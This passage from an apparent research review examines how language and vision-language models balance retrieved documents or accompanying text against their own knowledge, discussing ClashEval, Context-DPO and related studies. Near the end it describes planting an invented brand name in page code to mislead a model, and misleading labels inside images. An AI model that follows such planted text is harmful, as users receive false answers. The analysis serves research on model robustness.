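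There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. The training stages were general and did not specifically target prior-driven answers. The researchers also blurred the full-size pictures, which tends to weaken the measured effect of clarity. And *a* does not measure the evidence weight alone, because it could also rise if blur did more damage to the model's vision.

A better test would compare a model before and after training against prior-driven answers, on kinds of conflict that the training left out:

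1. Measure the log-odds without an image. A change here means that the training altered the prior or added a constant bias.
2. Measure how far clear pictures shift the log-odds from that starting point, both when they contradict the prior and when they agree with it. A larger evidence weight would increase both shifts by the same factor. A habit of avoiding the usual answer would not.
3. Repeat this with pictures blurred to several degrees at the model's input size. The shift should shrink as the evidence becomes weaker.
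4. Test the model with and without worked examples in the prompt. If accuracy on altered pictures rises only without the examples, the training has probably taught the model to use an ability it already had. If it rises in both cases, the model's vision may have improved.
5. Add passages that contradict the pictures and refit the two weights of Barua and colleagues. This would show whether the training changed the balance between images and text.

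Nobody appears to have done this for a model trained against prior-driven answers. The closest attempts are Chen and Li's comparison of log-probabilities with and without the image, and Lee's test with unrelated photographs. Neither varied how clear the images were, so neither can distinguish a model that weighs evidence better from one that follows every image more closely.

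## Does such training teach a model when evidence deserves trust?

To distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that simply follows it, researchers need cases where the evidence may be wrong. Such cases are easier to make with documents than with pictures, and they also come up in practice. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches for documents about the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A retrieved document may contradict what the model learned in training, and either may be wrong.

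Under Bayes' rule, an unreliable document is weak evidence, much like a blurred photograph. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model's prior favours the first by 19 to 1, and a document supports the second. If such documents are right 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 49 to 1 and the second answer has a probability of 72%. If they are right only 75% of the time, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the probability is 14%. A model can see that a photograph is blurred, but a false document can read just as well as a true one, so the model has to judge a document's reliability from other signs, such as its source, the plausibility of its claim and whether other evidence agrees.

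### From stubborn models to credulous ones

The first experiments were about models that ignored documents. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated:

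memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

They trained versions of T5, a language model from Google, to answer questions from passages. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest. It was also higher when the training passages had often lacked the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports the same pattern for models that read many passages at once. It is reasonable for a model trained on unhelpful passages to rely on them less, but this is an average level of trust, which doesn't help the model judge a particular passage.

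As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data and counted the substituted answer as correct. On new questions with familiar answers, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose by 7.1 points on questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4.4 points on news questions, so closer reading helped when the passage was right. However, the altered passages also taught the model to accept false statements.

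Before this training, when the researchers replaced a number or date in a passage with something nonsensical, such as the name of an organisation, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that distrusting such a passage may be reasonable.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models had seemed more resistant to contrary evidence than they were because they had been tested on crudely edited text. For example, a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there is poor evidence about capitals. The researchers instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting false answers, including one that named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited a government website. When such a passage was the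 only evidence, the models readily accepted it.

When the models received one passage supporting their remembered answer and one contradicting it, they tended to keep that answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it isn't necessarily a fault. Two equally strong opposing passages cancel out in log-odds and leave only the prior, so a model should keep its remembered answer. It would be biased if it gave the supporting passage more weight than an equally good opposing one.

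### How far a document moves an answer

Counting answers doesn't show how far a document moved the model. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a *persuasion score*, which compares the probability of every possible answer with and without the document:

persuasion score = sum over answers of P(answer | document, question) × log [P(answer | document, question) / P(answer | question)]

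The score is zero if the document changes nothing. Averaging it over many documents gives a *susceptibility score*, which measures how easily documents in general influence the model's answer to a question.

The team tested six models from the Pythia family on 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's official language is. On 73 of the 122 kinds of open question, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to change than its answers about invented ones. This is roughly what Bayes' rule requires, because a model that has read a great deal about something should need stronger evidence to change its answer. Less reassuringly, adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive on most yes/no questions, even though the word adds no evidence. It may simply have made the model more likely to say "yes".

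Unlike the evidence weight, the persuasion score also depends on the prior. A document worth 50 to 1 always moves a model with full evidence weight by 3.91 in log-odds. But its persuasion score is 0.60 if the model was undecided, 1.60 if it favoured the other answer by 19 to 1, and 0.05 if it already favoured the document's answer by 19 to 1. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that measures how far a document moves the model's answers towards a chosen target.

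### When correct knowledge yields to a false document

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) were mainly concerned with the opposite failure. They collected more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by different amounts. A dose could range from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value, and a name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

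The table separates questions on which only the model's own answer was right from those on which only the document was right.

| Model | Model right: follows the false document | Model right: keeps its own answer | Document right: follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
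| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. A test needs both kinds of document, because one with only correct documents would have rated the two models the same. Both models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

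Even GPT-4o rejected some documents. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, it answered 20 mg without a document, when the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. In general, the models followed a document less often when its value was further from the true one, or when they had been more confident without it. A rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the model's own answer lowered the rate at which it followed the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. A model that weighs evidence should show both tendencies, but they were too weak to prevent most of GPT-4o's errors.

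The models had more information about reliability than they used. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, ranked each confidence score against those of other answers of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following false documents fell by almost two thirds, while errors from keeping a wrong remembered answer quadrupled but remained less common. Choosing at random when to return to the model's own answer, with the same rate of this second kind of error, would have given an accuracy of only 57.5%.

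The models may also have followed documents partly because the standard prompt told them to use the retrieved text to answer the question. When the researchers told GPT-4 to use its own judgement as well, it followed documents less often, and its confidence in its own answer had more effect on whether it followed them.

### Preference training to follow the document

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) treated a model's rejection of a document as a fault and used preference training to correct it. They took facts about well-known people and places, had ChatGPT write passages containing them, and then changed the facts. In one altered passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American. Each preference pair contains a chosen answer with reasoning based on the altered passage and a rejected answer, which the team calls "stubborn", with reasoning based on the true facts. They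 trained on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

The results for questions that depend on a single altered fact are as follows:

| Model | Gives the document's false answer | Gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 25.6% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 44.3% → 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 40.5% → 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 43.3% → 11.6% |

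The training clearly worked, but every test document was false on the point in question, so the models improved only by following false documents more often. The team's test on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, also used only passages altered to be false, and the trained models gave the altered passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time.

The team also checked whether the models had forgotten what was true, using TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Scores changed by at most about two points. But TruthfulQA provides no documents, so it doesn't test whether a trained model would use its knowledge to reject a false document. In training, the chosen answer always agreed with the document, so a model could lower the loss by learning to follow any document, even one that gives a drug dose ten times too high.

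Part of the original "stubbornness" may have been a misunderstanding of the task, since "Where was Bobby Moore a citizen?" could reasonably be a question about the world rather than the document. Without training, a prompt that presented the document as an opinion and asked about that opinion raised Qwen2's figure from 24.0% to 58.0%, about two thirds of the full gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised the figure only to 24.8%, so the comparison with the rejected answer seems to have mattered a great deal.

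GPT-4o gave the document's answer to only 12.1% of these questions, the lowest rate of any model Bi and colleagues tested, although it followed most of the false documents in ClashEval. One likely reason is that they chose well-known facts, while many of the facts in ClashEval were obscure. They also scored answers more strictly, because an answer that mentioned the true fact didn't count as following the document. They treat 12.1% as a very poor score, but it would be a good score for a user who wants to know what is true.

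### Is following the document the right default?

There are good reasons for the goal behind Context-DPO. A model's knowledge goes out of date and doesn't include a company's private files, and a document is easier to correct than a model's memory. Many questions are also about the document itself. Someone who asks what a contract requires wants the terms of that contract, even if they are unusual, so the model's memory of other contracts is irrelevant. The user may also want the model to assume something false. On MQuAKE, a test in which the prompt tells the model to treat certain facts as changed, Context-DPO raised Qwen2's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.4% with one worked example.

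Wu and colleagues argue that a model should instead decide between the document and its own knowledge. They mention Google's AI search summaries, which advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the search found a mistaken or satirical page. A model that always follows its documents is only as reliable as the search, and anyone who can publish a web page can influence its answers.

How much accuracy a model could gain by judging which documents to trust depends on how often the documents are wrong and how often the model can answer correctly without them. Without documents, GPT-4o correctly answered 8.8% of ClashEval's news questions and 62.8% of its questions about sports records. Suppose 95% of the documents are right, and the model's accuracy from memory is the same whether the document is right or wrong. A model that always followed the document would then be right 95% of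 the time. One that rejected all the false documents and no others, and answered from memory instead, would score only 0.4 percentage points higher on news and 3.1 higher on sports records. If only 70% of the documents were right, it would gain 2.6 points on news and 18.8 on sports records.

Following the document is therefore a sensible default when someone has checked the documents or when the model knows little about the subject, but a poor one for open web searches on subjects the model knows well. A model that weighs evidence would behave differently in the two cases, but Context-DPO's preference pairs reward the same behaviour in both.

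### False text beside a picture

A vision-language model can also receive a picture and a text that disagree. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with three kinds of text: a true description sufficient to answer it, a false one that led to a wrong answer, and an irrelevant one. For example, the false description of a pizza topped with green pepper mentioned broccoli. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors, so a model that followed a false description was not simply obeying the prompt.

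The table shows results for photographs from VQA v2. The last two columns cover only questions that the model answered differently from the image alone than from the text alone. They show how often it gave the text-based answer rather than the image-based one when it had both the image and the text.

| Model | Accuracy, no text | Accuracy, true text | Accuracy, false text | Prefers text, true | Prefers text, false |
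|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 77.9% | 68.2% | 49.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 89.3% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 13.2% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

Deng and colleagues call this a "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which preferred true and false text equally often. Claude Sonnet used true text to correct its mistakes and rejected most of the false text. Barua and colleagues found that text that states its answer outright can be stronger evidence than an image. A high preference for text therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model distrusts images, and the difference between the last two columns is more informative.

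Some of the models' behavior was clearly faulty. Phi-3.5 preferred the text more often when it came before the image, although the order doesn't indicate which is right. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only lowered its average preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%.

The team then fine-tuned two models on just 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only questions, ordinary questions about images, and questions about images with true, false or irrelevant text. All the image questions came from VQA v2, so the other tests show how far the gains carried over. The last column below, calculated from the team's results, gives the share of true descriptions above which the training lowers overall accuracy.

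| Model and test | Accuracy, true text | Accuracy, false text | Break-even share of true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, photographs | 92.3% → 87.6% | 28.7% → 71.3% | 90% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, documents | 90.8% → 75.5% | 10.0% → 42.8% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, mathematics | 74.8% → 68.7% | 19.7% → 23.5% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, photographs | 92.8% → 87.0% | 50.8% → 82.7% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, documents | 95.1% → 93.1% | 57.5% → 84.3% | 93% |
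| Qwen2-VL-7B, mathematics | 77.8% → 74.0% | 28.9% → 40.3% | 75% |

The models became more selective about which text to trust, rather than just learning to ignore it. After training, LLaVA-NeXT-7B preferred the text's answer on photographs in 59.7% of cases when the text was true and 20.0% when it was false. Before training, the two shares were almost equal. GPT-4o had written both kinds of description in similar sentences, so the model must have told them apart mainly by comparing them with the picture or with its prior about what is plausible. The gap between true and false text also widened on mathematical figures, though by less. Training on both reliable and unreliable text can therefore teach a model some judgement about when to trust text, which Context-DPO's data did not reward.

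But after training, both models relied on the descriptions too little for many ordinary uses. If 95% of the descriptions were true, both would be less accurate on all three tests than before training. False descriptions were as common as true ones in the training data, and the models seem to have learned to rely on descriptions only as much as that mixture warrants. The early question-answering models similarly relied less on passages after training on poor ones. Deng and colleagues also report that without the text-only examples, models may reject text indiscriminately.

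### Misleading writing inside an image

The web page test shows how someone could exploit misplaced trust. The models had to identify the brand on a page from a screenshot and the text of the page's code. When the researchers inserted an invented brand name into the code, Molmo-7B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

Misleading words can also be inside the picture, as when someone sticks a label reading "pear" on an apple or prints a false title above a chart. Always following the image doesn't help, because the apple and the label are both in it. Ignoring all writing would also fail, since people often use these models to read signs, forms and labels. How much a model should trust the label depends on the question. The label is conclusive evidence of what is written on the fruit, but weak evidence of what the fruit is if the apple is clearly visible.

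Training that rewards a model for depending on the image could make such mistakes more common. If the corrupted image in mDPO lacks both the apple and the label, for example, the model can lower the image loss by using either. To learn which one to trust, it would need some examples in which the label is wrong.

### Training against two biases at once

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, tried to correct a model's reliance on language and on vision together. They use "language bias" to mean answering from the prior and "vision bias", more narrowly than the name suggests, to mean describing details of the image that the question didn't ask about.

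They produced examples of each fault by hiding part of the input. The model answered from the question alone when the image was hidden, and described the image at length when the question was hidden. They used both kinds of response as rejected answers in preference pairs, which they added to the original pairs from RLAIF-V.

An answer given without the image can still be right. If the model guesses that a bear is brown and the picture shows a brown bear, the guess isn't a bad answer, and penalising it could teach the model to avoid the usual answer. The team therefore changed the DPO loss for these pairs:

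loss = [1 − σ(margin)^*q*] / *q*

When *q* is close to zero, this is the ordinary DPO loss. A larger *q* reduces the influence of pairs on which the model has moved towards the rejected answer. If σ(margin) is 0.1 for such a pair, the strength of the update is 0.9 with ordinary DPO but 0.09 with *q* = 1. The method sets *q* from the average margin of each batch. This partly protects correct priors, but the loss doesn't measure whether a particular guess was right.

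On VLind-Bench, which tests reliance on priors, LLaVA-1.5-7B's language-prior score (higher is better) was 44.0 after this training and 25.4 after ordinary DPO. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B improved much less, from 21.2 to 25.1. The untrained 7B model had scored zero, so part of its gain may come from correcting some other problem, such as giving the same answer to every question. On AMBER, the share of the 7B model's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 20.7%. Saying less can't explain this drop, because the share of objects the model mentioned rose from 51.0% to 54.1%.

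None of the tests measured whether the trained model would return to its prior when a picture was too poor to answer the question from. A model could depend less on its prior and give fewer irrelevant details but still rely completely on every image. Zhang and colleagues end by asking whether bias is always harmful, and bias in the sense of relying on a prior is not.

### Would a lesson from pictures carry over to documents?

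If training on images taught a model to weigh evidence, the model should also handle conflicts between documents and memory better, and training on documents should help with images. The Context-DPO experiments covered only text, Zhang and colleagues tested only questions about images, and every test by Deng and colleagues included a picture. None of the three studies can show whether the effect of training carries over between images and documents.

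In Gulati and Raval's experiment, bad behaviour learned from photographs spread less to questions without images. This suggests that little might carry over from training against prior-driven answers, but the experiment did not test how a model weighs evidence.

A direct experiment would train some copies of one vision-language model on pictures and others on documents. In both sets, the evidence would sometimes be strong enough to override the prior and sometimes too weak. The model would need some way to judge that strength, such as blur in the pictures and the sources' past accuracy in the documents. A third group of copies would train on similar questions where the evidence doesn't conflict with the prior, to show the effect of extra training alone. Researchers would then test the picture-trained copies on documents and the document-trained copies on pictures.

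For the copies trained on pictures, the possible lessons would lead to different results on documents:

| What the training taught | Reliable document, model's memory wrong | Unreliable document, model's memory right | Reliable document, model's memory right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something specific to pictures | No change | No change | No change |
| Follow whatever the prompt supplies | More correct answers | Fewer correct answers | No loss |
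| Avoid the remembered answer | More correct answers | Fewer correct answers | Fewer correct answers |
| Weigh the evidence | More correct answers | No loss, perhaps a gain | No loss |

Most tests of conflicts measure only the first column, which could not distinguish the last three lessons. Researchers should also measure the log-odds with and without each document, because a model can weigh evidence better without changing many of its answers. If the model had learned to weigh evidence, reliable documents would shift the log-odds more than unreliable ones, and the difference would be larger than before training.
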